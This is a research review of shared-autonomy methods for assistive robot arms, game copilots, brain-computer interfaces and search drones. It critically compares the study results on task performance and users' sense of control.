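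In the second, harder task, the MICO arm held a fork, and the user had to line it up over one of three bites of food with a two-axis joystick. The robot then speared and served the bite by itself. Javdani and colleagues recruited 23 able-bodied people and analysed data from 22. Each person tried the joystick alone, blending, hindsight optimization and full autonomy, using each method five times.

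This time, people speared their bite more often with hindsight optimization than with blending or the joystick alone, although the difference from blending was only just significant. They also finished faster than with either, and eight of the 22 never had to switch modes. Blending was not significantly better than the joystick alone in success, time or mode switches. The hard part of the task came first, when the user had to turn the fork to point down, but the blending software took an average of 29 seconds to predict the user's choice with enough confidence to start helping. With hindsight optimization, the robot turned the fork without first having to identify the user's bite, because all three bites needed the fork pointing down.

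Preferences also changed. People ranked hindsight optimization above blending, and on average they ranked the plain joystick above both blending and full autonomy, though not significantly. The most likely explanation is that people accept less control when a task is hard enough. But the participants and joysticks also differed between the two studies, so difficulty may not fully explain the change.

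Full autonomy was the fastest method, but it let the software choose the bite. Its successes therefore don't show that people got the food they wanted, and one person complained that the robot "did not account for the marshmallow I wanted". The most valuable guidance here was the user's choice of food, which the robot had no other way of learning.

Javdani and colleagues also applied hindsight optimization to a robot that stamped gift boxes while a person tied ribbons round them. The robot had to avoid the box the person was working on. People spent less time waiting, and less time with their hands too close to the robot's, than they did with a robot that predicted their next box and then committed to a different one. Total completion times were mixed, because committing to one movement lets a robot use software that plans faster motions.

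### What the same push can mean

When the arm infers intent, it treats a push on the joystick as evidence about which object the user wants, as well as a motion command. A slight push can therefore redirect the arm for the rest of its path, whereas with the joystick alone the effect ends when the user lets go. Some people in the grasping study used this to let the robot do most of the moving, and pushed just enough to send it to the right object. One never pushed along the axis in which all three objects lay in the same direction, because the robot was already moving the arm that way. People who preferred blending often pushed against the robot throughout, which suggests that they wanted to reach the object by a different route.

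The two meanings can also conflict. Suppose the camera places a bite of food 1 cm to the right of where it really is, and the user nudges the fork left to correct this. The user means the nudge as a motion command, but the robot's list of goals contains only the three bites at the positions the camera reported. The nudge may barely change their probabilities, and the robot moves the fork back. Javdani and colleagues observed this in the feeding study. The method kept pulling the fork towards the wrong place, though some users managed to correct the position anyway. Milli and colleagues found a similar problem in their simulations, where a robot overrode good orders because its model left out something the person cared about.

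One remedy is to reduce the assistance when the user keeps pushing against it. Another is to design the system without a list of goals, like the copilot in the next section.

### Showing the user what the robot has inferred

A user who can't tell what the robot has inferred may keep steering long after it has identified the right object. Hoegerman and colleagues tested the effect of displaying the probability of each goal on a screen. In an online study, 25 people watched the start of an animated arm's movement and decided whether to steer it or let it continue. In the laboratory, 10 people guided a real arm to a green cube with a gamepad. Both groups gave significantly less input when they could see the probabilities, and the laboratory group preferred having the display.

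This changes what the robot can infer about the user's goal from their input. A user who sees that the robot already favours the cup they want has little reason to push, so a user who does push probably wants the other cup. Hoegerman and colleagues therefore changed the cost formula to multiply the length of the push by the probability on the screen. The formula then gives a higher value to a push towards a goal that the robot already favours, which makes that push less likely under the model.

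In the two-cup example, suppose the hand is at its starting point, the screen shows a 77 per cent probability that the user wants the red cup, and the user pushes 5 cm to the right. The original formula returns the probabilities to about 50 per cent each, while the new one raises the blue cup's probability to 63 per cent. The robot learns more from the same push because it takes into account what the user could see. If the user lets go, the robot gradually takes more control.

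Hoegerman and colleagues then tested the whole method with 12 people on three kitchen tasks, such as fetching a salt shaker. The method needed fewer inputs than Javdani and colleagues' method, with or without the display. But the new method also included the rule for taking more control when the user lets go, so the test can't show how much of the saving came from the new formula.

A screen also draws the user's eyes away from the arm. Chen, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Shared Autonomy Assisted by Impedance-Driven Anisotropic Guidance Field*, convey the robot's estimate through how the arm responds. While the robot's confidence is low, the arm is sluggish when the user steers away from the most likely object and moves more freely towards it. Once confidence is high, the arm pulls towards the object.

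In the study, 12 people fetched stationery from a desk under three conditions: keeping to one object, switching objects once, or wavering between objects. Ordinary blending saved time compared with plain remote control, but it didn't bring the directions of the user's and the robot's commands into closer agreement, and the commands agreed less when users wavered. Adding the new response improved both time and agreement, and 10 of the 12 people preferred it. Better agreement could mean that people understood the robot, or that they gave in to it. The wavering was also artificial, since people switched objects when cued by a sound.

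### Performance against the feeling of control

The complaint that the robot has a mind of its own is about what psychologists call the sense of agency, a person's feeling of causing what happens. One theory is that people compare the result they expected from an action with what happened, and the feeling weakens when the two don't match. Shared control creates a mismatch whenever the robot changes the direction of a command.

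In *The Sense of Agency in Assistive Robotics Using Shared Autonomy*, Collier, Narayan and Admoni (2025) tested 24 people with an arm that followed a weighted average of the user's direction and the robot's, with α as the robot's weight. In the first part of the study, the researchers set α without telling people its value. People grasped a can with α at 0, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 and 1, and then rated statements such as "I felt as if I was controlling the movement of the robot arm". Their ratings fell as α rose.

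Across the 120 grasps, the hand tended to take longer paths when people felt more in control, with a correlation of 0.52. Collier and colleagues interpret this as a trade-off between performance and sense of agency. The trade-off is partly built in, because the robot's command always pointed straight at the object, so a higher α straightened the path. Still, in some grasps with a high α and a nearly direct path, people rated their sense of agency above neutral. Collier and colleagues suggest that a robot could continuously measure the angle between the user's command and the arm's motion to roughly estimate part of the user's sense of agency.

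In the second part, people set α themselves with a dial, which they could turn at any time while grasping a bottle or a golf ball on a tee. Of the 192 trials, 54 per cent had an average α at or close to 0.5, 20 per cent had an average around 1, and 5 per cent had an average of 0. The dial started at 0.5, and in two-thirds of the trials α didn't change during the grasp, so these averages aren't clear evidence that people preferred an even split. People may have liked the setting, or they may not have wanted another control to think about.

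More people chose full assistance than none, but the conditions favoured the robot. The researchers had given it the correct object, so it never had to infer one. The arm also moved only while the user pushed the stick, so even at α = 1 the user controlled when and how fast it moved. People would probably have chosen less assistance if the robot had sometimes guessed wrong.

Most participants in these studies were able-bodied, and people who depend on an assistive arm every day may weigh control differently. Collier and colleagues cite an earlier three-week study of people with spinal cord injuries, in which full autonomy took significantly less effort than manual control but received a lower average satisfaction score.

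How much control people want also depends on the stakes. In *Preserving Sense of Agency*, Yang, Patel and colleagues (2025) surveyed 21 people about four kinds of household robot: one that acts on its own, one the user teaches by demonstration, one a hired operator controls remotely, and one the user controls remotely. For watering plants or fetching the mail, people mostly preferred the first two. For fetching medicine or preparing a snack for a child with allergies, they overwhelmingly ranked the robot they controlled themselves first and the autonomous one last.

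People expected to feel much more agency with a robot they had taught than with one the manufacturer had programmed, although both act on their own. On the study's five-point scale, they predicted 2.5 for the taught robot and 1.5 for the programmed one, compared with 3.4 for a robot they controlled directly. So a person can feel in charge of a robot without steering it, if they decided beforehand how it should behave. The participants, mostly young, educated women, were responding to written scenarios, and none of the four options was an arm that shares each movement with its user.

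### Assistance from pretrained robot models

The systems described so far need a list of objects and a way to calculate the cost of reaching each one. A vision-language-action model (VLA) needs neither. It is a neural network, trained on images, text and recordings of robot movements, that turns camera images and an instruction such as "put the grape in the drawer" into arm movements. VLAs can attempt many tasks but often fail at them, so two systems from 2026 add a person with a joystick. Both use a VLA called π0.5 without retraining it to work with a user.

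In *Assistron* (Song, Fu and colleagues, 2026), the user says what they want and the VLA moves the arm towards the object. Such models often make mistakes when grasping and releasing, so a second network monitors images from the wrist camera. When it detects that contact is near and the VLA is about to open or close the gripper, the system prompts the user to take part. The user can also step in at any other time.

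In Assistron, the VLA produces a movement by starting from random noise and refining it in steps. The joystick command steers each step, rather than being averaged with the VLA's finished command. Song and colleagues treat the joystick command as a noisy measurement of the movement the user wants, and the VLA's usual output as the prior. They apply Bayes' rule to the movement itself, whereas earlier systems applied it to a list of goals. In a separate test on one task, steering each step gave shorter paths than a weighted average.

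*SAPS* (Zhou, Yang and colleagues, 2026) is simpler. The VLA controls the arm until the user touches the joystick, and then one of three rules combines their commands. The first gives the user full control, the second averages the commands equally, and the third sets the robot's weight by how well the two directions agree:

α = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−6 cos θ))

where θ is the angle between the commands. When both point the same way, α is almost 1. At right angles it is 0.5, and when they are opposed it is almost 0, so the user can take over by pushing directly against the robot.

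This rule still has trouble with partial disagreement. In the earlier jug example, the person steered left around the jug and the software steered right, but both commands pointed mainly forward. The rule would therefore treat them as largely in agreement and give the robot a weight of 0.94. The hand would miss the jug, but on the side the user didn't choose. Zhou and colleagues acknowledge that their blending rules can cause collisions when the user and the VLA steer different ways around an obstacle.

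The main results were:

| Test on a real arm | VLA alone | Joystick alone | Shared control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assistron, 17 people: share of five subtasks completed | 13.7% | 96.3% | 91.3% |
| SAPS, 13 people: share of trials completed | 8.3% | 34.5% | 64.3% to 77.4%, depending on the rule |

In both studies, human guidance raised success by 56 to 78 percentage points, without accounting for the user's effort. In the Assistron test, the VLA working alone already had people's spoken instructions, so telling the robot the goal was clearly not enough, and it also needed help with the movements. In one case, it kept hovering at a drawer it had just opened until the user pulled it away.

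How much the robot helped the human is less clear. Compared with the joystick alone, shared control roughly doubled success in one study and slightly lowered it in the other. Much of this difference comes from how hard each test made the joystick to use. SAPS users watched the arm through a webcam, had 50 seconds for each attempt, and failed if they knocked an object over. Assistron users had seven minutes for the whole set of tasks. In a separate simulated test of SAPS, an expert using only the joystick completed 47 per cent of subtasks within the standard time limit and 87 per cent when given three times as long.

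Assistron mainly reduced effort. People gave joystick or voice input for 57 per cent of the time and reported less mental and physical effort than with the joystick alone, although the tasks took slightly longer (325 seconds rather than 306). They also trusted the system less and felt less strongly that it did what they wanted. Song and colleagues found that people who were slow with the joystick gained the most time from Assistron. Some of that pattern would appear by chance, because anyone who happened to do badly with the joystick would seem to improve afterwards.

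SAPS users were active for slightly less than half the time. They also reported a lower workload on the real arm, where none of the 13 ranked the joystick alone first. In simulation, however, averaging the user's and the VLA's commands equally did no better than the joystick alone, at 44 per cent success. In one simulated task, the user had to keep moving in the opposite direction to the VLA, so the two commands cancelled out.

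Neither study shows that these systems suit the people assistive arms are meant for. All 17 of Assistron's participants were able-bodied. Zhou and colleagues tested SAPS at home with one man with quadriplegia, who worked large joysticks with his shoulders and was very experienced at controlling robots. On the real arm, SAPS cut his task times by 15.5 per cent without changing his success rate. But he rated its workload at 37 to 44 points out of 100, compared with 27.5 for the joystick alone, which he ranked first. He had no training with SAPS and didn't know which rule was active, so practice might have changed his mind.

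## A copilot that corrects a struggling pilot

In Lunar Lander, a simple video game, the player uses a main engine and two side thrusters to set a spacecraft down between two flags. The craft keeps drifting and turning after a thruster stops, and beginners usually crash. Researchers use the game to test copilots, AI agents that adjust or replace a human pilot's commands. In these tests, the flags are in a new place each round and the copilot isn't given their location. It can learn to keep the craft upright, but only the pilot knows where to land.

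### Overriding only the worst commands

The assistive arm needed a list of objects and a model of how people steer towards them. *Shared Autonomy via Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Reddy, Dragan and Levine, 2018) removes both requirements by using reinforcement learning, in which a program tries actions and learns from the rewards that follow. The copilot is a neural network that receives the craft's position, speed and tilt, and the pilot's current command. It estimates each action's value, meaning the future reward expected after taking it. Part of the reward is a penalty for speed and tilt, which is the same for every pilot. The rest comes at the end of the flight, as a large reward for landing between the flags or a large penalty for crashing or leaving the screen. Since pilots tend to steer towards the flags, the network can learn which actions lead to high reward after each command,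 without an explicit representation of the goal.

The copilot could simply take the action with the highest value. But pilots steer by watching what their commands do, so their commands get worse if the copilot keeps ignoring them. Reddy and colleagues therefore have the copilot consider every action whose value is close enough to the best, and choose the one nearest to the pilot's command. An action is close enough if

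value − worst value ≥ (1 − tolerance) × (best value − worst value)

At a tolerance of 0, only the best action qualifies, so the copilot flies the craft. At 1, every action qualifies, so the pilot's command always goes through. Reddy and colleagues write the tolerance as α, but its scale is the reverse of the α in linear blending, where 1 gave the robot full control.

Suppose the craft is falling too fast, and the pilot steers left towards the flags with the main engine off. The game has six possible actions. Here are four of them, with invented values:

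| Action | Value | Value above the worst | Parts shared with the pilot's command | Allowed at tolerance 0.2 (needs 80) | Allowed at tolerance 0.5 (needs 50) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Main engine only | 30 | 100 | 0 | Yes | Yes |
| Left, main engine on | 20 | 90 | 1 | Yes | Yes |
| Left, main engine off (the pilot's command) | −10 | 60 | 2 | No | Yes |
| Right, main engine off | −70 | 0 | 1 | No | No |

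At a tolerance of 0.2, the copilot steers left as the pilot wanted but also fires the main engine. At 0.5, it carries out the pilot's command unchanged. The copilot's estimates are the same in both cases, so the tolerance alone sets the autonomy level.

Because the rule measures every action against the worst one, a disastrous option makes the copilot more lenient about the others. If steering right had a value of −570, the pilot's command would score 560 out of 600, and the copilot would allow it even at a tolerance of 0.2, although the command would be no safer.

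### What the pilot and the copilot each add

Reddy and colleagues first tested the copilot with simulated pilots. The laggy pilot could fly but repeated its last action 85 per cent of the time. The noisy pilot acted at random 30 per cent of the time. The direction-only pilot fired a side thruster to move towards the flags, without accounting for gravity.

| Simulated pilot | Alone: landed at the flags | Alone: crashed | With copilot: landed at the flags | With copilot: crashed |
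|---|---|---|---|---|
| Laggy | 15% | 75% | 28.7% | 18.6% |
| Noisy | 15% | 70% | 24% | 16% |
| Direction-only | 0% | 100% | 6% | 65% |
| None (copilot alone) | – | – | 2.6% | 15.6% |

The copilot alone seldom crashed, but it rarely landed in the right place. The table shows that the copilot's help raised the laggy pilot's success rate by 13.7 percentage points, while the pilot's guidance raised the copilot's success rate by 26.1 points.

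The standard game was too hard for people, so Reddy and colleagues strengthened the craft's legs. Twelve people flew 30 rounds alone and 30 with a copilot that had practised without a pilot and then adapted to them. The tolerance was 0.6, but fell to 0 whenever they pressed no key. All 12 landed significantly more often and crashed significantly less often with the copilot. Pilot and copilot together landed more often than the copilot did alone, but also crashed more often. Some people found the copilot inconsistent, or complained that it slowed the descent too much in order to keep the craft steady.

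In a second study, four people flew a real quadrotor drone. They had 30 seconds to land it on a pad with its camera pointing at a particular object, such as a red chair, and could see only what the camera saw. The copilot knew where the pad was but not which object the pilot wanted to watch. Success again improved significantly with the copilot, although Reddy and colleagues call the evidence from four people mainly anecdotal. People first turned the drone towards the object, then let the copilot fly it to the pad. The tolerance was 1 while the pilot pressed a key and 0 otherwise, so the pilot and the copilot took turns. The study is therefore evidence for traded control with a learned copilot, not for choosing the nearest good action.

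The copilot was sometimes less effective without a list of goals. When Reddy and colleagues gave it the possible landing sites and a good model of the laggy pilot, Bayesian goal inference of the kind used for assistive arms worked better than learning from raw commands.

### Intervening only when every goal would benefit

A fixed tolerance gives the pilot as much freedom just before a crash as in calm flight. In *Shared Autonomy with IDA*, McMahan, Peng and colleagues (2024) replaced it with Interventional Diffusion Assistance (IDA), a method that tests each command.

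McMahan and colleagues first trained an expert program with access to the flags' locations, recorded 10 million of its moves, and deleted the locations from the recordings. They then trained a diffusion model, a type of neural network that learns to remove random noise, on the recordings. During the game, the copilot adds some noise to the pilot's command and the model removes it. The result is closer to what the expert would do but keeps some of the pilot's command. They took this part from a 2023 system by Yoneda and colleagues, which always carried out the altered command.

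IDA carries out the copilot's command only if it is estimated to be better than the pilot's for every possible landing site. For each site, the software compares the two commands using the expert's value estimates, and scores +1 if the copilot's is better and −1 if it is worse. It then averages the scores over all the sites, and the average must be exactly 1 for the copilot to intervene.

The game had nine possible landing sites. If the pilot steers hard left, the copilot's command may be better for eight of them but worse for the leftmost. The average is 7/9, and the copilot leaves the pilot's command in place because the pilot may want the leftmost site. But if the pilot fires the main engine in a way that will flip the craft over, the copilot's command is better for all nine. No choice of site could explain the pilot's command, so it is almost certainly a mistake. The copilot intervened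 mostly at the start of a round, when the game gives the craft a random shove, and at touchdown.

### What the lower bound depends on

McMahan and colleagues also prove a lower bound on the total reward to expect with IDA:

reward with IDA ≥ reward of the pilot alone − β × R × (γ ÷ (1 − γ))² × D

Here β is the intervention rate, weighted by how much the two command choices differ. R is the gap between the highest and lowest reward possible in one step, and D is the average disagreement between the pilot and the copilot, on a scale from 0 to 2. The discount factor γ, which is below 1, reduces the value of a reward for each step of delay. The bound also relies on the expert's value estimates being correct.

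The copilot almost never intervenes when the pilot is nearly perfect, so β is close to 0 and the pilot loses almost nothing by having IDA. The bound is much weaker for an ordinary pilot. With γ at 0.99, a common choice, the squared term is 9,801. If R and D are both 1, the bound allows a loss of 98 points at an intervention rate of 1 per cent, while the best and worst possible games differ by only 100 points.

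A second bound, with 1 − β in place of β, compares IDA with a copilot that always acts. McMahan and colleagues use it to argue that a very poor pilot does at least as well with IDA as with the always-active copilot. But the proof assumes that whenever the copilot holds back, the pilot's command is at least as good as the copilot's for every goal. IDA's test doesn't guarantee this, because the copilot also holds back when the pilot's command is worse for eight of the nine sites, and the pilot's real goal may be one of the eight.

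The experiments are better evidence about ordinary pilots. McMahan and colleagues tested simulated pilots and eight people who had never played the game. Each person flew 90 rounds under each condition without knowing which was active.

| Result | Pilot alone | Always-active copilot | IDA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated expert: landed at the flags | 100% | 93.3% | 100% |
| Simulated laggy pilot: landed at the flags | 61% | 92% | 100% |
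| Simulated noisy pilot: landed at the flags | 21% | 75% | 83% |
| People: landed at the flags | 14.0% | 68.2% | 91.7% |
| People: crashed | 85.8% | 3.6% | 8.2% |
| People: landed elsewhere | 0.2% | 14.4% | 0.0% |
| People: ran out of time | 0.0% | 13.8% | 0.1% |

The always-active copilot prevented more crashes, but in 28 per cent of rounds the craft landed in the wrong place or never landed. It might still be the better choice if a crash would destroy a real vehicle. People rated IDA as the easiest condition and felt that their inputs affected the flight about as much as when they flew alone. These success rates can't be compared with those of Reddy and colleagues, because the two groups used different versions of the game. Without help, the laggy pilot landed 15 per cent of the time in one version and 61 per cent in the other.

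### Copilots that need less preparation

The 2018 copilot had to practise with each pilot, and IDA needs an expert program that can already do the task. Outside games, such a program is often the hardest part to obtain, and anyone who has one may no longer need a pilot. Assistron and SAPS, the joystick systems described earlier, use a general-purpose robot model instead.

Sha, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient and Reliable Teleoperation through Real-to-Sim-to-Real Shared Autonomy*, avoid the need for an expert by training a copilot that only makes corrections. It adds a residual, a small change in position, rotation or grip, to the operator's command. They recorded less than five minutes of people controlling a real robot arm remotely, and built a simulation of the task and an operator. At each point, the simulated operator finds recorded moments when the hand was in a similar position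 and replays a short stretch of what the person did next. The copilot learned by trial and error to correct this operator, then moved to the real arm without further training.

Sixteen people tested the copilot on assembly tasks with less than a millimetre of clearance. Twelve novices fitted a gear or a peg, and four experienced operators threaded a nut onto a bolt. Overall, the copilot raised success rates, by up to 30 per cent for the nut, and generally shortened completion times. In the peg task, it held the gripper steady above the peg but let the person decide when to grasp. People also reported less effort and more satisfaction, but they knew when the copilot was on, and the instructions had told them what it would do for them. The participants were all male students, and the experienced operators each made only five attempts per method.

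The copilot also made people's demonstrations more useful for training robots. Sha and colleagues trained one policy on successful gear demonstrations made with the copilot and another on the same number made without it. The first inserted the gear in 9 of 20 attempts and the second in none.

### When the pilot's commands are noisy

A brain-computer interface turns brain activity into commands. Electroencephalography (EEG) can measure this activity with electrodes on the scalp. It requires no surgery, but its signals are noisy, so a person may know exactly where they want a robot arm to go and still struggle to send it there.

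Lee, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Brain–computer interface control with artificial intelligence copilots*, tested two copilots for people using EEG: one to help them move a cursor to targets, and one to help them pick up and place blocks with a robot arm. Two of the researchers, McMahan and Kao, also worked on IDA. The abstract, as quoted by Special Education Today, reports that a participant with paralysis hit targets at 3.9 times the usual rate with the cursor copilot. With the robot-arm copilot, the participant could move randomly chosen blocks to random locations, which they couldn't do alone. UCLA Samueli's *AI Co-Pilot Boosts Noninvasive Brain-Computer Interface by Interpreting User Intent* (2025) describes a participant moving four blocks with the copilot's help.

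A ratio of 3.9 could describe a rise from one hit a minute to about four or from ten to 39, which would mean very different things in daily life. Both comparisons are with the person working alone, so they measure the value of the copilot's help, not the person's guidance. Science Media Centre Spain's *AI used to improve brain-computer interfaces for people with paralysis* (2025) says the participant has paraplegia, which typically affects the legs and spares the arms. People who can't use their arms would have more to gain from a robot arm, and the copilot may work differently for them.

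When the input is noisy, it also matters which decisions depend on it. *Levels of shared autonomy in brain-robot interfaces* (Douglas, Di Vincenzo and colleagues, 2026) combined EEG with muscle signals and eye tracking to control kitchen robots at three autonomy levels. At the lowest level, the user chose the objects and actions and steered the robot around the kitchen. At the middle level, the user still chose what the robot should do, but the robot drove itself to the landmark the user looked at. At the highest level, the user chose a food item and the robot did everything else.

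*Brain-controlled assistive robots work best when they share the workload with users* (Setionago, 2026) describes a study of thirty healthy adults in a virtual kitchen. The highest level of robot autonomy was the fastest and took the least mental effort, but people felt less in control and succeeded 66.7 per cent of the time, compared with 80 per cent at the middle level. The lowest level was the most tiring and led to poorer performance. The researchers attribute the middle level's advantage to the eye tracker, which was accurate enough to make up for errors in the EEG signal. If each person made one attempt at each level, the difference in success rates would be only four people, so the advantage may not be reliable.

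An editorial on the research, *Brain-Computer Interfaces (BCIs) for daily activities*, concludes that increasing autonomy can reduce workload while preserving accuracy. The success rates support this only up to the middle level of autonomy. At the highest level, the robot needs very little guidance, but it may carry out a long sequence of actions based on one misread choice.

### Who gains most from a copilot

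One explanation for these results is that a copilot helps most when the pilot is weak but knows the goal. Much of the evidence fits. In Lunar Lander, IDA added nothing to the simulated expert's success rate, 39 percentage points to the laggy pilot's, 62 to the noisy pilot's and about 78 to the human beginners'. Part of this pattern is inevitable, because a pilot who always lands has no room to improve. The explanation fails a stricter test, because some weak pilots who know the goal don't gain much.

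A pilot's knowledge of the goal helps only if the copilot has learned how that pilot's commands reveal it. The direction-only pilot always knew where the flags were, but in the first set of runs the copilot raised its success rate only from 0 to 6 per cent. In another experiment by Reddy and colleagues, the same pilot landed 46 per cent of the time with a copilot trained to assist it, 10 per cent with one trained on the noisy pilot, and 0 per cent with one trained on the laggy pilot.

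Simulated pilots in the assembly tasks show the same thing. The operator built from recordings of people got 16 per cent of the way through turning the nut without help, and 81 per cent with Sha and colleagues' copilot, which had trained with that operator. A different imitation of a human operator got 3 per cent of the way alone and only 21 per cent with the same copilot. For a near-perfect operator fitting the peg, the copilot reduced progress from 99 to 93 per cent.

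How much IDA helps also depends on the task. McMahan and colleagues tested it on Reacher too, where a simulated two-jointed arm has to touch targets that can appear anywhere within its reach. IDA doubled the noisy pilot's rate from 1.6 to 3.3 targets a minute, still far below the expert's 18.8. IDA probably had little to correct because few of the arm's movements are wrong for every possible target, whereas in Lunar Lander, tipping over is wrong wherever the flags are. The always-active copilot hit no targets in this test, even when assisting the expert, possibly because it couldn't infer the target's exact position from the pilot's commands.

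A copilot can therefore help a weak pilot with a known goal only if it can recognise the kind of mistakes the pilot makes and correct them without hiding or overriding what the pilot is trying to do.

### Unusual goals and empowerment

A copilot trained on common goals may block an unusual one. IDA tests whether the copilot's command is better for every goal on a list, but the pilot's goal may not be on it. Suppose a pilot wants to fly low over the flags to inspect them and then climb away. If the list contains only landings, the copilot may treat the climb as a mistake for all nine sites and prevent it. Reddy and colleagues' copilot has no such list, but its reward penalises speed, so a pilot with a good reason to descend fast would have to work against the copilot.

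McMahan and colleagues tested a milder version of the problem in Reacher. They trained the value estimates on only five target positions and then let targets appear anywhere. The noisy pilot still hit 2.4 targets a minute with the copilot, compared with 1.6 alone, and the expert's score hardly dropped. But the new goals were still points for the arm to touch, so the test doesn't show what happens when someone wants to do something else with the arm.

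A longer list would protect more goals but make the copilot less useful, because one goal that favours the pilot's command is enough to prevent an intervention. For example, if the list included crashing on purpose, IDA would have to let the pilot crash.

Du, Tiomkin and colleagues (2020), in *AvE*, propose an assistant that doesn't try to work out the goal. It increases the person's empowerment, a measure of how many different future situations their actions can bring about. In a simple case, empowerment is the logarithm of the number of distinct states within reach. If an upright craft could reach eight distinct places in the next few seconds and a tumbling one only two, their empowerment in base-2 logarithms would be 3 and 1. The assistant learns from the sum

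reward = ordinary task reward + c × the person's empowerment

where c sets how much empowerment counts. Exact empowerment takes too long to compute during a game, so for Lunar Lander the software simulates ten random flights from the current position and measures how widely their end points are spread.

Du and colleagues first compared empowerment with goal inference on a grid where an assistant could move four heavy blocks surrounding a simulated person. With two candidate goals, one of them correct, goal inference got the person to the goal every time, in an average of 2.6 steps. When the true goal was missing from the list, it succeeded in only 55 per cent of trials, and when every square was a candidate, in 50 per cent. In the failed trials, the assistant put a block on the true goal. The person then waited beside the block, which gave the assistant no further evidence of the goal. The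 empowerment assistant succeeded every time but took 4.8 steps on average, because it cleared space without knowing where the person was heading. Du and colleagues suggest combining the methods, since an assistant that switched to empowerment when the person got stuck would move the block away.

Twenty people also played Lunar Lander with two copilots, one trained with the empowerment term and one without. They succeeded 33 per cent of the time with the empowerment copilot and 17 per cent with the other. The empowerment copilot steadied and slowed the craft, and people said it made parts of the task easier. They gave it higher average ratings for control, but the difference was not significant after correction for the number of questions asked.

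Empowerment can also block the pilot's goal, which in this game is always to land. When Du and colleagues made c too large, the copilot overrode the pilot and kept the craft hovering. A craft on the ground has very few places left to go, so a copilot that mainly preserves the pilot's options may prevent a landing.

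## Operators who direct search robots

Unlike the pilots in Lunar Lander, people who direct search robots usually can't give the task their full attention, because they may also have to brief a rescue team, mark victims on a floor plan or look after several robots at once. Even so, people still steer most robots at disaster sites by hand. After the Fukushima nuclear accident in 2011, briefly trained plant workers in protective suits drove robots for hours, although the robots had some autonomous functions. Chiou, Hawes and Stolkin (2019), in *Mixed-Initiative variable autonomy for remotely operated mobile robots*, attribute this to a lack of trust in autonomy.

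More autonomy would leave operators more attention for their other work, but it could make the search harder for them to follow or influence.

### From routes to priorities

Schlafly, Prabhakar and colleagues (2024), in *Collaborative robots can augment human cognition in regret-sensitive tasks*, tested several ways of directing three drones in virtual reality. Twenty-five people moved through a virtual city, collecting treasures while adversaries chased them. The drones searched the city, and when they found someone, a dot appeared for three seconds on a small map in the player's view. According to *Measuring Human-Robot Team Benefits Under Time Pressure in a Virtual Reality Testbed*, by Popović, Schlafly and colleagues, which describes the same game, the drones couldn't tell adversaries from harmless pedestrians. The player therefore had to judge which dots to avoid.

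Each person played ten five-minute rounds, covering five conditions in two versions of the city. The headset blocked players' view of the real world, so they gave instructions on a tablet whose surface they could read by touch.

| Condition | What the player specified | What the drones worked out | Actions needed to redirect all three drones |
|---|---|---|---|
| No robots | – | – | – |
| Waypoint control | A route for each drone | How to follow the route | 12 |
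| User coverage control | Areas to search, shaded on the tablet | Their own routes | 3 |
| Shared coverage control | Areas to search, shaded on the tablet | Further areas to search, and their own routes | 3 |
| Fully autonomous coverage control | Nothing | Areas and routes | 0 |

In the three coverage conditions, the drones tried to spend more time in areas that a map marked as higher priority. Under full autonomy, the software drew this map from the player's blind spots and the places where the drones had recently found people. It had no information about where the player wanted to go. Under shared control, the software averaged its map with the player's, giving each equal weight.

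Averaging priorities with equal weights is safer than averaging commands. In the jug example, the average of two good commands led the robot arm into a collision. Suppose the player's map gives 80 per cent of the priority to the street ahead and 10 per cent to the area behind, while the software's map gives them 10 and 70 per cent. The shared map gives them 45 and 40 per cent, so the drones search both, though each area gets less time than one side wanted.

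### Measuring attention and decisions

Schlafly and colleagues counted the instructions players gave in each round. They also used an electrocardiogram to estimate cognitive availability, or how much mental capacity a person has to spare. The heart tends to beat faster under mental load, so they treated a longer average interval between beats as a sign of more spare capacity. However, heart rate also responds to excitement and movement, and waypoint control required the most tapping and drawing.

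To judge the players' decisions, a program calculated the expected score for each possible turn at every crossing. It looked six crossings ahead, which gives 4⁶ = 4,096 possible routes, and used only information available to the player. The player's regret was

regret = expected score of the best turn − expected score of the turn taken

Schlafly and colleagues took a player's regret, the difference in value between the best turn and the one the player took, and divided it by the difference between the best and worst turns. If the four turns were worth 1, 0.6, 0 and −1 points, a player who took the one worth 0.6 would have a regret of 0.4, or 0.2 after the division. Because the measure accounts for what the player knew, a sensible turn based on poor information from the drones still has low regret.

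The program computed the optimum by averaging over all the routes that could follow a turn, so it could assign regret to someone who had a good plan for the next few crossings. The analysis also left out decisions in which the best and worst turns differed by 3 points or more. A life was worth 3 points, so the results provide little evidence about the most dangerous moments.

### Why the player's intent mattered

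Players gave fewer instructions, had more cognitive availability and made better decisions as the drones became more autonomous. Shared control and full autonomy both improved all three measures compared with waypoint control, although full autonomy reduced instructions only because it didn't accept any.

Only shared control improved the game score compared with having no robots. Waypoint control made almost no difference, which suggests that the effort of directing the drones offset the benefit of their information. Full autonomy also made almost no difference. Players had attention to spare and chose their turns well, but they couldn't tell the drones which streets they were about to enter. Under shared control, players could shade the area between themselves and the next treasure, then deal with an adversary while the drones kept searching.

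The evidence for the higher score is weaker than for the other changes. Schlafly and colleagues made four comparisons with the no-robots condition, and the one for shared control had a p-value of 0.031. A strict correction for four tests would require a value below 0.0125. In a separate test, the autonomy level did affect the score overall, which the team attributes to the better results with shared control.

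The 25 players were also experienced gamers. After collecting the data, Schlafly and colleagues excluded people who had played video games for less than 1,000 hours. Popović and colleagues analysed eight such novices alongside eight experienced players. The experienced players gained modestly from shared control, though the effect of the control method on their scores fell just short of significance. The novices scored lower with shared control than with full autonomy or user coverage control, but not significantly. They scored significantly higher with full autonomy than with waypoint control. The two papers appear to draw on the same pool of participants, so this isn't an independent replication. Still, the results suggest that guidance has to be easy enough for the person giving it, and that a control method that suits gamers may be too hard for rescue workers.

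### When people can't see what their partner is doing

In the treasure game, the player's map showed the drones' positions and discoveries. Johnson, Bradshaw and colleagues (2012), in *Autonomy and Interdependence in Human-Agent-Robot Teams*, tested what happens when an agent becomes more autonomous without sharing such information. They were interested in interdependence, where what one team member should do depends on what another is doing. For example, if the agent is already fetching a red block, the person should look for the next colour.

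Twenty-four students each worked with a software agent in a simulated building. Each pair had to collect coloured blocks from nine rooms and deliver them in a set order. The student and the agent each controlled a figure that could carry blocks. They couldn't see each other, and each could see only the blocks in the room its figure was in.

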